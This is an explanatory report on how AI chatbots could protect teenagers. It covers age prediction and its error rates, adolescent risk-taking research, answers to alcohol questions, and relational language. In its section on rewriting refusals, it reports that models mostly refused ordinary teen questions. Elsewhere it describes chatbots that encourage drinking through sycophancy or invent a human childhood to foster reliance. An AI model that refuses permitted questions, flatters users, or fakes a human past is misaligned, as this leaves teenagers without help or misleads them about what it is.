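Age bands would reduce this problem. Improvement in executive function slows at around 15 or 16, so a company that wanted to divide its teenage users into two groups might do so at that age. But ability doesn't jump at any one age, and abilities overlap enough between neighbouring ages that many 14-year-olds would be more capable than many of the 16-year-olds given greater freedom.

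The company would also need to know each teenager's age to within about a year, but many have given a false one. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 by the child-protection charity Thorn, found that nearly half said they had used a platform, website or app before reaching its minimum age. A girl who signs up at 11 and claims to be 13 will be recorded as 15 when she turns 13, and as an adult when she turns 16. Age bands therefore suit settings where a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct, such as the default time for Quiet Hours.

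Protections could instead go to teenagers who show signs of vulnerability. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey in which 35% of children who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the vulnerable children were nearly three times as likely as other children to use companion apps such as Character.AI or Replika, and that 23% of them used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to. Similarly, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI in the Chinese study, and Nagata and colleagues describe a cross-sectional study in which adolescents who struggled with impulse control, emotions and planning were more likely to use generative AI.

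These findings suggest that vulnerability may be a better guide to risk than age, and a rule based on it could also protect a 19-year-old in crisis. But the British survey counted children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a physical or mental health condition that required professional help, and a chatbot company would have to guess these things from private conversations. It would miss teenagers who hide their troubles, and if it then restricted the chatbot for those it identified, it might take something away from children who have nobody else to talk to.

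A combination of the three approaches probably works best. The company can withhold from everyone under 18 the few things that no teenager needs from a chatbot, such as romantic role-play, and use age bands only for defaults that a family can change. It can also offer extra help to users of any age who show signs of distress, and should add support before it removes features. This is a judgement about which mistakes are most tolerable, as none of the evidence above comes from an experiment that compared the three approaches.

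### How age prediction works

All of these schemes depend on the company knowing who is under 18. Asking for a date of birth is simple, but users can easily lie, and checking everyone's identity documents would be intrusive. OpenAI has chosen age prediction, which uses account data and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company's model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how their use changes over time. When the company is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version. A more recent help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The estimate can change, so the system may move someone to ChatGPT for Teens after months on the adult version.

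An adult in that position can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government identity document. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. After verification, age prediction stops for that account.

OpenAI says on the help page that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rates. The Decoder and Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, both cite Wall Street Journal reporting that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would leave about 12 million of them with the adult version. The 12% figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, so the current rate may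 be lower.

The 12% also covers only minors mistaken for adults, and a system could bring that rate to zero by classing every user as a minor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, with adults stuck in the teenage version and some resenting having to hand over more personal details to get out. Complaints show that this happens but not how often, and without that rate nobody outside the company can judge how good the system is.

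### What the errors cost

A hypothetical service has 1,000 users, 150 of whom are minors. Its age-prediction system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore places 135 minors and about 43 of the 850 adults in the teenage version, and misses 15 minors. Adults make up almost a quarter of the people in the teenage version, even though the system misjudges only one adult in 20.

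The share of adults in the teenage version depends heavily on who uses the service. With the same error rates but only 50 minors among the 1,000 users, the system would find 45 minors and restrict about 48 adults, so slightly more than half of the people in the teenage version would be adults. A company therefore can't assume that a system that works well on an app full of teenagers will work as well on its office software, which has few teenage users.

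The company can catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. Suppose that this raises the share of minors it finds to 98% and the share of adults it wrongly flags to 15%:

| Evidence needed to flag an account | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 135 | 15 | about 43 |
| Weaker | 147 | 3 | about 128 |

The change protects 12 more minors and restricts 85 more adults, or about seven adults for each minor. It is worth making if failing to protect a minor does more than about seven times as much harm as restricting an adult.

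Most adults mistaken for teenagers suffer modest harm. They lose some content, such as violent or romantic role-play, until they verify their age with a selfie. The harm is greater for those who have no identity document, distrust face scans or use ChatGPT for work that the teenage version interferes with, such as writing a crime novel. But adults usually notice the mistake and have a reason to correct it. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets sexual or violent role-play that the teenage version would restrict, and has little reason to report the error. A parent cannot fix it alone, because OpenAI lets only the teenager verify the age on the account, and the parent may have to link the accounts again after a mistaken move to an adult account. This difference is a good argument for wrongly restricting more adults in order to miss fewer minors, provided that adults can prove their age quickly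 and privately.

The harm from missing a minor also depends on the minor's age. If most of the 15 missed minors are a few months short of 18, the system is doing well. If they are 13-year-olds who stay up late and talk about adult subjects, it may be missing some of the teenagers who most need protection. A reviewer should therefore ask for both error rates and the share of minors missed at each age.

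### Whether to exclude minors altogether

Some of OpenAI's critics think that no teenage version of ChatGPT is good enough yet. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. It found that some protections held up, including refusing explicit sexual role-play, but that others failed and some had become worse. The institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer something safe and suited to their development, and Fowler (2026) makes the same case for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*. The institute worries partly that a product labelled as safe for teenagers gives parents false confidence. A sufficiently improved teenage version would meet its demand.

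Companion apps have faced stronger pressure. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. A month earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, arguing that companies would not protect children unless the law made them. California passed a milder law that autumn, which lets minors keep using companion chatbots but requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), US state legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law.

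The case for giving teenagers access to AI with protections is that they will use it anyway, as OpenAI's Lauren Jonas argues, and that they benefit from it. The benefits Hinduja lists include help with learning, creative exploration, and company for isolated young people. He says chatbots are not inherently dangerous but are "not yet consistently safe for young people", and asks for reliable age checks and independent audits.

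Excluding teenagers doesn't avoid the errors of age prediction, because the company still has to identify them. Suppose the hypothetical service, which recognised 135 minors and missed 15, closes the 135 accounts, and a third of those minors get back in by passing as adults, perhaps using an older sibling's selfie. Then 60 minors use the adult version instead of 15, and 90 don't use the service at all.

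If the adult version does one unit of harm to each minor who uses it and the teenage version does *h* units, exclusion does 60 units of harm and keeping the teenage version does 15 + 135*h*. Exclusion does less harm only if *h* is greater than one third, which is the share of excluded teenagers who got back in. The threshold equals that share whatever its value, so exclusion reduces harm on this service when the teenage version's harm per user, as a fraction of the adult version's, is greater than the fraction of excluded teenagers who would evade the ban.

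The two sides seem to disagree about these two numbers. The institute's tests suggest that the teenage version leaves a good deal of the harm in place, and Jonas's argument depends on many excluded teenagers finding another way to use AI. Both numbers are guesses for now. The calculation also leaves out whatever the 90 teenagers lose, and any harm they suffer on other services. They would probably lose more without a general assistant than without a companion app, so the case for exclusion is stronger for companion apps.

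Children's rights law adds a principle missing from a calculation of harm, that children should gain freedom as they mature. Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child says that parents should guide children in line with their "evolving capacities", and Article 12 gives children's views more weight as they grow older and more mature. On this principle, a 17-year-old should have more freedom and privacy than a 13-year-old, which counts against both a total ban and a single strict rule for all minors. But the Convention also requires states to protect children from harm and to treat their best interests as a primary consideration, so people who think chatbots are dangerous can cite it too. The United States has signed the Convention but has not ratified it.

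Teenagers' views are mixed. Young people who spoke to Hopelab, a US youth mental health organisation, mentioned a need for more regulation and for age-based restrictions. One 16-year-old boy warned that a complete ban would remove all the benefits. Others felt that companies were pushing AI on them and wanted more choice about whether to use it at all. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* describes workshops in which participants wanted mental health chatbots to offer both choice and safety, and made it clear that one design would not suit everyone. These comments are about limits and design, and a teenager who supports an age limit may still object to a company guessing her age from what she types, or to showing her face to a camera to prove it.

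## Answering questions about risky behaviour

A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about alcohol may be preparing for a health class, or she may be at a party holding a drink. The company has to decide what the model should tell her and whether her circumstances should change the answer. When Neugnot-Cerioli consulted product teams, they kept asking when a model should refuse or deflect a request. Research on risk-taking is relevant because teenagers seem to reason about as well as adults in some situations and less well in others.

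### The maturity gap

Calm reasoning reaches adult level years before self-control under emotion or social pressure does, a difference psychologists call the maturity gap. The main evidence is the 11-country study mentioned earlier, *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019). It tested people aged 10 to 30 in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States.

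Each person spent two hours on computer tasks and questionnaires. The researchers measured cognitive capacity with a test of working memory, a test of repeating digits backwards, and a count of how many words people could produce in a minute. Their score for psychosocial maturity combined four things:

- how well people said they resisted their friends' influence;
- how far they preferred a larger reward later to a smaller one now;
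- how quickly they learned to avoid the losing decks in a card game;
- how long they thought before making the first move in a puzzle.

Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. Psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range. The combined data therefore support the claim that self-control is still improving after 18, but they don't show an age at which the improvement stops.

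Reasoning plateaued at around 16 in every country except Jordan. Self-control varied much more. In the United States it improved through the teens and levelled off in the twenties, while in Colombia it improved until the mid-twenties and then declined. In Jordan and Kenya it had no reliable relationship with age. In *Coming of Age*, a dissertation on the same project, Icenogle (2018) adds that in some countries self-control matured at the same age as reasoning or earlier. A company can therefore be more confident that reasoning matures before self-control in American teenagers than in Kenyan ones.

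Even in the United States, it is uncertain how self-control changes with age. Medical Xpress (2009) describes an earlier American study that Icenogle and colleagues set out to repeat. In that study, psychosocial maturity did not differ between any of the age groups from 10 to 17, and only people aged 22 and over did clearly better than 16- and 17-year-olds. Both studies suggest that 16-year-olds have less self-control than adults, but their results differ on whether 16-year-olds have more than 12-year-olds, so they offer little help in setting age bands.

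The study of 11 countries also has a limitation that matters a good deal for chatbots. Staff tested people individually in quiet places such as homes and schools, so no participant had to make a decision under pressure from friends. The questionnaire on friends' influence recorded only what people believed about themselves. To find out whether social pressure makes teenagers decide worse, researchers have to expose them to it and observe their decisions.

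Icenogle and colleagues recommend a legal age limit of 16 for decisions that people can usually make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and a limit of 18 or later for decisions where these may impair judgement. A chatbot can apply the same idea to a single user, who may be able to weigh a risk when calm and unhurried but be much less able to do so under these pressures.

### What happens when friends are watching

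Gardner and Steinberg describe a well-known experiment on peer pressure in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005). They divided 306 people into adolescents aged 13 to 16, youths aged 18 to 22, and adults aged 24 and over. They then randomly assigned the people in each age group to take part either alone or with two others of the same age.

Participants played Chicken, a driving game whose rules are given in *The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking* (Defoe, 2016). When a traffic light turns yellow, the player decides whether to stop the car or keep driving. Driving further earns more points, but a wall may appear at any moment, and a player who hits it loses the points.

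Being with other people roughly doubled risk-taking among adolescents and raised it by about half among students, but made no difference among adults. The experiment does well on two of the tests for a developmental finding, since it included adults and randomly assigned people to take part alone or with others.

Later studies have found much weaker effects. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect … only Present in Males?*, gave a similar driving game to 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16, who played alone or with two classmates of the same sex. Overall, the presence of classmates made no difference to how much risk pupils took. Boys and girls took equal risks alone, but boys took more than girls when classmates were present. The experiment was flawed because only 79 of the 120 pupils in the group condition finished the game, and those playing "alone" sat in a room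 with others, though far apart and wearing headphones.

*Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) is a meta-analysis that pools results from 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants. On average, observation by peers increased risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen teenager with peers watching would take more risks than a randomly chosen teenager without them about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if peers had no effect.

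The effect also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the true effects follow a bell curve, an audience would make teenagers more cautious in more than a quarter of settings. *Explore with Me*, for example, found that being watched by a peer reduced adolescents' risk-taking in a game, although it made them explore more.

Peers' preferences explain part of the variation. In the meta-analysis, being observed by peers had a significant effect only when the peers also expressed a preference for risk. *Explore with Me* (Lorenz and Kray, 2022) describes an experiment by Haddad and colleagues in which a peer's encouragement increased risk-taking in both adolescents and adults, while silent observation increased it only in adolescents.

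Teenagers may be influenced most by seeing what their peers do. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) pooled 79 reports on many kinds of behaviour, including helpful behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations. Adolescents were more likely to do something after seeing peers do it than when peers were only present or gave feedback. So the danger to a teenager at a party probably depends more on what the other people are doing and urging them to do than on how many people are there.

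### The dual-systems model and its critics

The dual-systems model is an influential explanation of why adolescents take risks. According to the model, the brain systems that respond to reward become more active around puberty, while those that control impulses mature slowly into the twenties. An adolescent can therefore control her impulses well enough in a calm setting, but in an exciting one her response to reward overpowers that control, and she takes a risk she would have rejected when calm. In a social version of the model, being with friends is itself rewarding, so their presence makes a risky choice more attractive.

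Laurence Steinberg, one of the model's main proponents, looked for this mechanism with his colleague Jason Chein. Temple University's *Study finds presence of peers heightens teen sensitivity to rewards* (2011) describes how they scanned the brains of adolescents, young adults and adults during a simulated driving game. They concluded that the presence of peers makes teenagers more sensitive to the reward a risk offers. But they inferred a feeling of reward from brain activity, and this kind of reverse inference is weaker evidence for the model than a direct measure of what teenagers wanted.

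The model also seems to fit what happens outside the laboratory. Defoe writes that death rates rise by at least 200% from childhood to adolescence, which she attributes to preventable risks, and that binge drinking is more common in adolescence than at any other stage of life.

The strongest criticism comes from Defoe's own research. If an imbalance specific to adolescence causes risk-taking, adolescents should take more risks than both children and adults. *Heightened adolescent risk-taking* summarises the first meta-analysis of age differences in laboratory risk-taking tasks, which she and her colleagues published in 2015. Adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children, and they took fewer risks than children when a task let people opt out of the gamble. Adolescents aged 11 to 13 took more risks in the laboratory than those aged 14 to 19, whereas older adolescents take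 more risks in real life.

Defoe and colleagues attribute the difference between risk-taking in the laboratory and in ordinary life to exposure. Everyone in the laboratory gets the same gamble, but in ordinary life an 11-year-old seldom gets a chance to drink or drive, while a 17-year-old gets many. On this account, much of the rise in dangerous behaviour during the teens comes from having more opportunities, and steadily improving self-control counteracts that rise.

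Supporters of the model can reply that most laboratory tasks are too dull to test it. The model predicts an imbalance when adolescents are excited, and choosing between two gambles on a screen, with nobody watching, may not excite anyone. The 2015 meta-analysis gives this reply some support. According to Scientific American's *Teenagers are no more risk taking than children*, it found that adolescents, unlike adults, were especially willing to take risks when they could see the outcome immediately.

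The reply is reasonable, but it means the model depends on experiments that do add excitement, and in those experiments an audience has only a small effect on average. The model's claim that self-control matures slowly has fairly good support, at least in the United States, but there is much weaker support for its claim that a sharp rise in the appeal of rewards makes adolescence uniquely risky.

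### What still holds if the model is wrong

A chatbot should properly answer the questions teenagers ask when calm, even if the critics are right that teenagers get into trouble mainly because they meet new opportunities with little experience. This conclusion depends on the finding that reasoning is close to adult level by about 16, which neither side of the dispute denies.

If exposure is the main cause, there is more reason to prepare a teenager in advance. Someone who has never been to a party with alcohol doesn't know that people will refill her glass without asking, or that the person driving her home may have been drinking. She can learn these things from a few sentences before she goes.

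Slowing down an urgent decision also remains sensible, since people of any age may choose badly when others rush them. But there would no longer be a reason to reserve this help for teenagers. Haddad and colleagues found that encouragement made adults take more risks too, so a 30-year-old whose colleagues are pressing him to drink should get the same sort of answer.

Some design ideas depend on the model of adolescent development being right. A company might refuse to discuss anything exciting with users who have just reached puberty, on the theory that they can't resist rewards. Or it might assume that a teenager who asks about a risk has already half decided to take it. The evidence is too weak to justify either approach, and both would deny information to many teenagers who are only curious.

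### Whether an AI can act as a peer

A chatbot's mere presence probably affects a teenager less than her friends' presence does, because it has no standing among them. But even an observer who is neither a friend nor in the room can affect how much risk adolescents take. In one experiment, they gambled more when they believed that an unknown peer in the next room was watching them. They thought the observer was a person, however, and most teenagers know that ChatGPT isn't one.

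A chatbot can encourage or discourage a teenager, and *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that is enough to change how much risk teenagers take. The researchers recruited Italian pupils aged 16 to 18 and analysed the results of 113 of them, 80 boys and 33 girls. The pupils played a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon adds to the score but may burst the balloon. They inflated 30 balloons alone, then another 30 with an on-screen avatar that looked like either a young adult or a robot.

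The avatar spoke every three to seven seconds. It encouraged about half the pupils with phrases such as "don't be afraid" or "don't stop", and urged the others to be cautious. The phrases were scripted, so unlike a chatbot, the avatar did not respond to what a pupil wrote.

Pupils who heard warnings pumped about 10% less than they had alone, an average of 1,042 pumps compared with 1,158. Encouragement made almost no difference, with averages of 1,204 alone and 1,202 with the avatar. The human and robot avatars had similar effects. Nagata and colleagues, who cite the study in their review, write that adolescents exposed to encouraging avatars behaved more riskily. These pupils did take more risks than those who heard warnings, but no more than they had taken alone.

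The result is harder to interpret because everyone played alone first. Di Dio and colleagues suggest that pupils may have taken extra risks in that game to learn how it worked. If so, risk-taking would have fallen in the second game anyway, and encouragement may have kept it up. Encouragement would then have a larger effect than it appears to, and warnings a smaller one. The difference between the two groups in the second game is more reliable, because both played the games in the same order.

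Pupils who heard warnings also earned about a quarter fewer points than they had when playing alone. Being more cautious can lower a player's score in this game, so the experiment shows that an artificial voice can change how much risk teenagers take, but not that it improves their judgement.

Other evidence suggests that encouragement from a machine can increase risk-taking. Di Dio and colleagues describe a similar study by Hanoch and colleagues, in which undergraduates took more risks when a robot urged them on than when they played alone or with a silent robot. Those participants were older, though, and a robot on the table may have more presence than an avatar on a screen. Di Dio and colleagues also point to research in which adolescents followed a peer's recommendations more than an adult's, while children did the opposite. An avatar that looked and talked like a 16-year-old might therefore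 have had more influence.

The safest conclusion for a designer is that a chatbot should never act like a friend who wants a teenager to drink. A companion character might do this as part of its role, and an assistant might do it through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of good advice. The model should also be careful with claims about what other teenagers do. If seeing peers drink makes a teenager more likely to drink, reading that "most people your age have tried it" might do the same, especially if it isn't true. None of these studies tested that sentence, but an answer loses almost nothing by omitting it.

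### Wording that a teenager will accept

A model can give sound advice in a way that makes a teenager ignore it. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea of reactance, the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. A girl who reads "you must not go to this party" may become more determined to go, or may stop asking the chatbot about parties. Adults react like this too, so every version of a product should use respectful wording.

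Teenagers may also call for care because they are more sensitive to disrespect than younger children are. In a 2018 article, the psychologists David Yeager, Ronald Dahl and Carol Dweck argued that programmes meant to improve adolescents' behaviour often fail because they treat adolescents like younger children. They say the desire for status and respect grows stronger around puberty, so a lecture that a nine-year-old accepts from an adult can seem insulting to a 15-year-old, who learns from it mainly that the adult thinks she is incompetent.

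Christopher Bryan, Yeager and colleagues tried a different approach with eighth-graders, mostly aged 13 or 14, at a school in Texas. Some pupils read ordinary advice about healthy eating. Others read an exposé that described how food companies use marketing to manipulate people and presented healthy eating as a way to resist. The next day, in what seemed an unrelated setting, the pupils who had read the exposé chose healthier snacks. In a later study, the researchers found that the effect on school canteen purchases lasted about three months, mainly among boys.

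This experiment is useful evidence because it measured what pupils ate, while most studies of advice measure only what people say they intend to do. But the pupils read a text in a classroom, which is very different from talking to a chatbot. The experiment also included no adults, so we can't tell whether the approach works better for teenagers than for adults.

Alcohol at a party is also a harder case than a snack. The exposé made healthy eating look independent and admirable, but at a party the admired people may be the ones drinking. A chatbot can't change that in a sentence, but it can help her refuse without losing face, for instance by suggesting she say that she has to be up early for training.

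A model can support a teenager's autonomy and still recommend a choice. It can tell a 15-year-old that not drinking is the safest choice, explain why, and then discuss what she plans to do. The explanation should be accurate and complete enough for her to judge it herself. If the model exaggerates the danger to frighten her, it may lose her trust when she sees a friend drink two beers and come to no harm.

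### Rewriting refusals into guidance

Companies can write such principles into the model's instructions, but the model may refuse anyway. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of repairing the model's answers. The system first sorts the user's message into one of five areas: sexual content and boundaries, abusive language and social harm, self-harm and mental health, risky or illegal behaviour, and substance use. The chatbot then writes its answer, and the system checks whether the answer is unsafe or amounts to a refusal. If it is neither, the user gets it unchanged.

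If the answer fails a check, a language model rewrites it under rules for that area. For substance use, the model must remove any help with obtaining, using or hiding a substance, including advice on dosage. It must add non-judgemental health information, healthier ways of coping and, where appropriate, a suggestion to seek support.

An and colleagues gave 513 prompts to four openly available models, all far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. Most of the prompts came from two existing tests of how safely models answer minors. Of the 2,052 answers, 262 failed a check. Of these, 237 were refusals and only 25 were unsafe.

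Rewriting turned 177 of the 262 (about 68%) into answers that were safe and did not refuse. For substance use, it was 37 of 58 (64%). The rate ranged from 95 of 99 (96%) for Qwen to 31 of 91 (34%) for Llama. Rewriting every answer, including the good ones, worked less well and made Llama refuse more often. A company that adopted this approach would need to test it on its own model, because the results differ so much between models.

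No teenager read any of these answers, so the results don't show whether a 15-year-old would find the advice useful or follow it. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard, labelled which answers were unsafe, and two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, scored the quality of the failed answers before and after rewriting. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score for constructive guidance rose from 3.65 to 4.09, and the average for useful information rose from 3.54 to 3.93. The two models' scores were only moderately correlated, between 0.32 and 0.62 depending on the quality being scored.

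The researchers also assume part of what they want to prove in how they measure success. They count every refusal as a failure, including a refusal to help a teenager buy a fake identity card. Some of those refusals may have been right, and a rewritten answer that discusses the dangers of fake identity cards isn't obviously better than a polite refusal.

The rule about dosage should stop a model from helping a teenager work out how much to drink to get drunk. But if the rewriting removes every quantity, it may also remove the fact that a large glass of spirits can contain several ordinary drinks. Designers should base the rule on the purpose of the number, then check it against examples where the number helps a teenager get drunk and examples where it warns them how much they are drinking.

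### A question about alcohol before a party

A hypothetical 15-year-old asks a chatbot on Tuesday what alcohol does and how much is safe, because there will be alcohol at a party on Saturday. She has four days to consider the answer, nobody is hurrying her, and her ability to reason about it is close to an adult's.

Now suppose she asks for the first time at eleven on Saturday night. Everyone is doing shots, someone has called her a baby, and she wants to know how many she can have without being sick. She is as intelligent as she was on Tuesday, but she has perhaps a minute to decide, and the people around her are encouraging her to drink and showing her how.

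The company could train its model to answer in one of three ways:

| Answer | On Tuesday, at home | On Saturday, at the party |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | She looks elsewhere, and may not ask again | The people with the shots become her only advisers |
| Plain information | She can read it, question it and use it | It may be too long to read, and any number may become a target |
| Information with a pause and a plan | She also decides in advance what to do if someone hands her a drink | She gets one key fact, a reason to wait and a way out |

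On Tuesday, plain information is already a good answer. The model can explain that the risk depends on body size, food and medicines, and that no amount is reliably safe for someone her age. The most useful fact is probably that a drink can take half an hour or more to have its full effect. The 2015 meta-analysis suggests that adolescents take more risks when they see the outcome immediately. If so, shots are misleading, because she may feel fine at first after drinking three.

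The model can help a teenager make a plan by adding only a little text to its answer. It can ask how she's getting home, which friend will leave with her if she wants to go, and what she'll say if someone offers her a drink. If she decides what to say beforehand, she won't have to invent a reply under pressure.

On Saturday, the order and length of the answer matter more. The model might write: "Shots take a while to hit, so you can't tell yet how drunk you'll be. Get some water and step outside before you decide. If you want to go, say you've got training early and text your lift." It can then add that someone who can't be woken or is breathing slowly needs an ambulance, and offer to explain more.

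The pause is meant to give her time to think away from the pressure. In the Medical Xpress report, Steinberg says that a 16-year-old finds it very hard to resist peer pressure in a heated situation, and that there is usually no time to talk to an adult. A chatbot on her phone could partly fill that gap and help her reach an adult. None of the experiments above compared these three answers, so the case for the third is a judgement based on indirect evidence.

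The model also has to infer whether a teenager asking about drinking is at home or at a party. The time of night, the present tense and any mention of other people are useful clues, but a pupil may do her homework at eleven at night, and a girl at a party may type only "how many shots is too many". The company can avoid relying on a guess by putting the urgent advice at the top of every answer about drinking. That advice takes only a few seconds to read, and it may be all that a teenager at a party reads.

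Some parents will object that any of this information makes drinking seem acceptable, and it may lead some teenagers to drink who otherwise wouldn't. Suppose 60 of every 100 teenagers who get a refusal go on to drink, and an answer with a plan makes each drinker 20% less likely to come to harm. The answer then reduces overall harm as long as fewer than 75 in 100 drink, because 75 × 0.8 = 60. If it cuts each drinker's risk by only 5%, the limit falls to about 63, and the parents' objection becomes much stronger.

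Nobody knows either of these numbers for a chatbot, and we can't get them from an automatic judge's scores. In the meantime, one advantage of the answer on Saturday is that most of it gives reasons to stop or leave. It's hard to see how telling her to get some water and text the person giving her a lift would persuade a hesitant teenager to drink. A detailed table of how many drinks produce which effects might do so, so the model should leave it out.

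The model should still refuse some related requests, such as how to hide the smell from her parents or get a friend drunk without his noticing. It can refuse in a sentence and remain willing to talk about the party. If she writes that a friend has passed out and won't wake up, the model should tell her to call an ambulance before it does anything else. A message suggesting that she wants to die calls for a different procedure, even if it comes during a conversation about alcohol.

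## Choosing how human the system should sound

A teenager tells a chatbot that her best friend gets jealous whenever she talks to anyone else. The chatbot could suggest that she wait until they are both calm, offer her an opening sentence, and add that she can talk to a trusted adult if she gets stuck. Or it could give much the same advice but begin with "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and end by asking her to report what the friend says next. Neugnot-Cerioli prints both replies, which come from an exercise at the iRAISE Lab, the workshop for AI companies and child development specialists.

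A filter for harmful content would allow both replies. But the second includes an invented childhood and invites the girl to manage her friendship through the chatbot, one message at a time. It uses relational language, wording that presents the system as someone who cares. A company has to decide how much of this language to allow in its version for teenagers, based on how the language affects them and what they would lose without it.

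### Why people see someone in a machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, intentions or awareness to something that isn't human. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that it has three main causes. The first is that people know far more about human minds than about any other kind, so they use that knowledge to interpret whatever behaves like a person. The second is that people want to explain and predict what things do. A boy whose chatbot suddenly gives short answers may decide that it is annoyed with him, because annoyance is an explanation he understands. The third is the desire for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see a companion in something that responds to them.

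Adolescence probably strengthens the desire for company, because teenagers turn from their parents towards their peers and become more sensitive to acceptance and rejection. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, argue that a chatbot that writes "I understand you" exploits a teenager's drive to attach to peers and belong.

But teenagers understand machines better than young children do, which may make them less likely to anthropomorphise a chatbot. Radesky and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of 6- to 10-year-olds believed that an AI assistant could be a friend. We therefore can't tell from Epley's theory whether a 15-year-old will anthropomorphise a chatbot more than an 8-year-old or a 40-year-old will, and none of the experiments below compares teenagers' reactions with adults'.

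Most teenagers know that a chatbot isn't a person, but according to Neugnot-Cerioli, many can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" at the same time. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 52 university students in Singapore. The students chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day over five days, and kept a journal for another five days. They rated AI as more empathic and more alive after the chats than after the journaling, but no more humanlike. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may see a chatbot as a separate kind of living thing.

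*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, most of them probably by teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion they knew was artificial. The posts can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for words connected with attachment and distress and used a language model to guess which users were 13 to 17. But they show that users can become attached to a system without being mistaken about what it is.

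Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the sense of a relationship with a companion chatbot to three features: it responds to what the user has just written, remembers earlier conversations, and seems to have a personality and point of view. A rule that stops a chatbot from claiming feelings changes only how much of a personality it seems to have. The chatbot can still answer within seconds at two in the morning and remember a jealous friend's name.

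### What young adolescents preferred

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested relational language on 284 pairs in the United States, each consisting of a child aged 11 to 15 and a parent. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The language model GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations, which were almost the same length.

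In the relational version, the chatbot writes "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you" and tells the student it is proud of them. In the transparent version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through. Both versions encourage the student to raise the problem with the group.

Among the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational style, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the relational style and 28.8% the transparent one. These percentages exclude anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who chose neither. When everyone is counted, about 60% of adolescents and half of parents preferred the relational style.

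The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, so dropping relational language may make a chatbot seem less useful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which they do count as significant. Their test of helpfulness also adjusted for the children's background. Given how widely the ratings spread, a simple comparison of each child's two scores would have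 found a clear difference.

### Who was drawn to the relational style

Kim and colleagues also asked parents about their child's relationships and asked the children about their own anxiety and stress. Most of these measures used a scale on which the average for young people is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Adolescents who preferred the relational style averaged 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style. The relational group's friendships scored about 4 points lower than those of adolescents who liked both styles. The relational group also averaged 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9 for the transparent group, and reported more stress, though the difference in stress became less certain when the researchers adjusted for the children's AI use and diagnoses. Parents' reports of depressive symptoms did not differ reliably.

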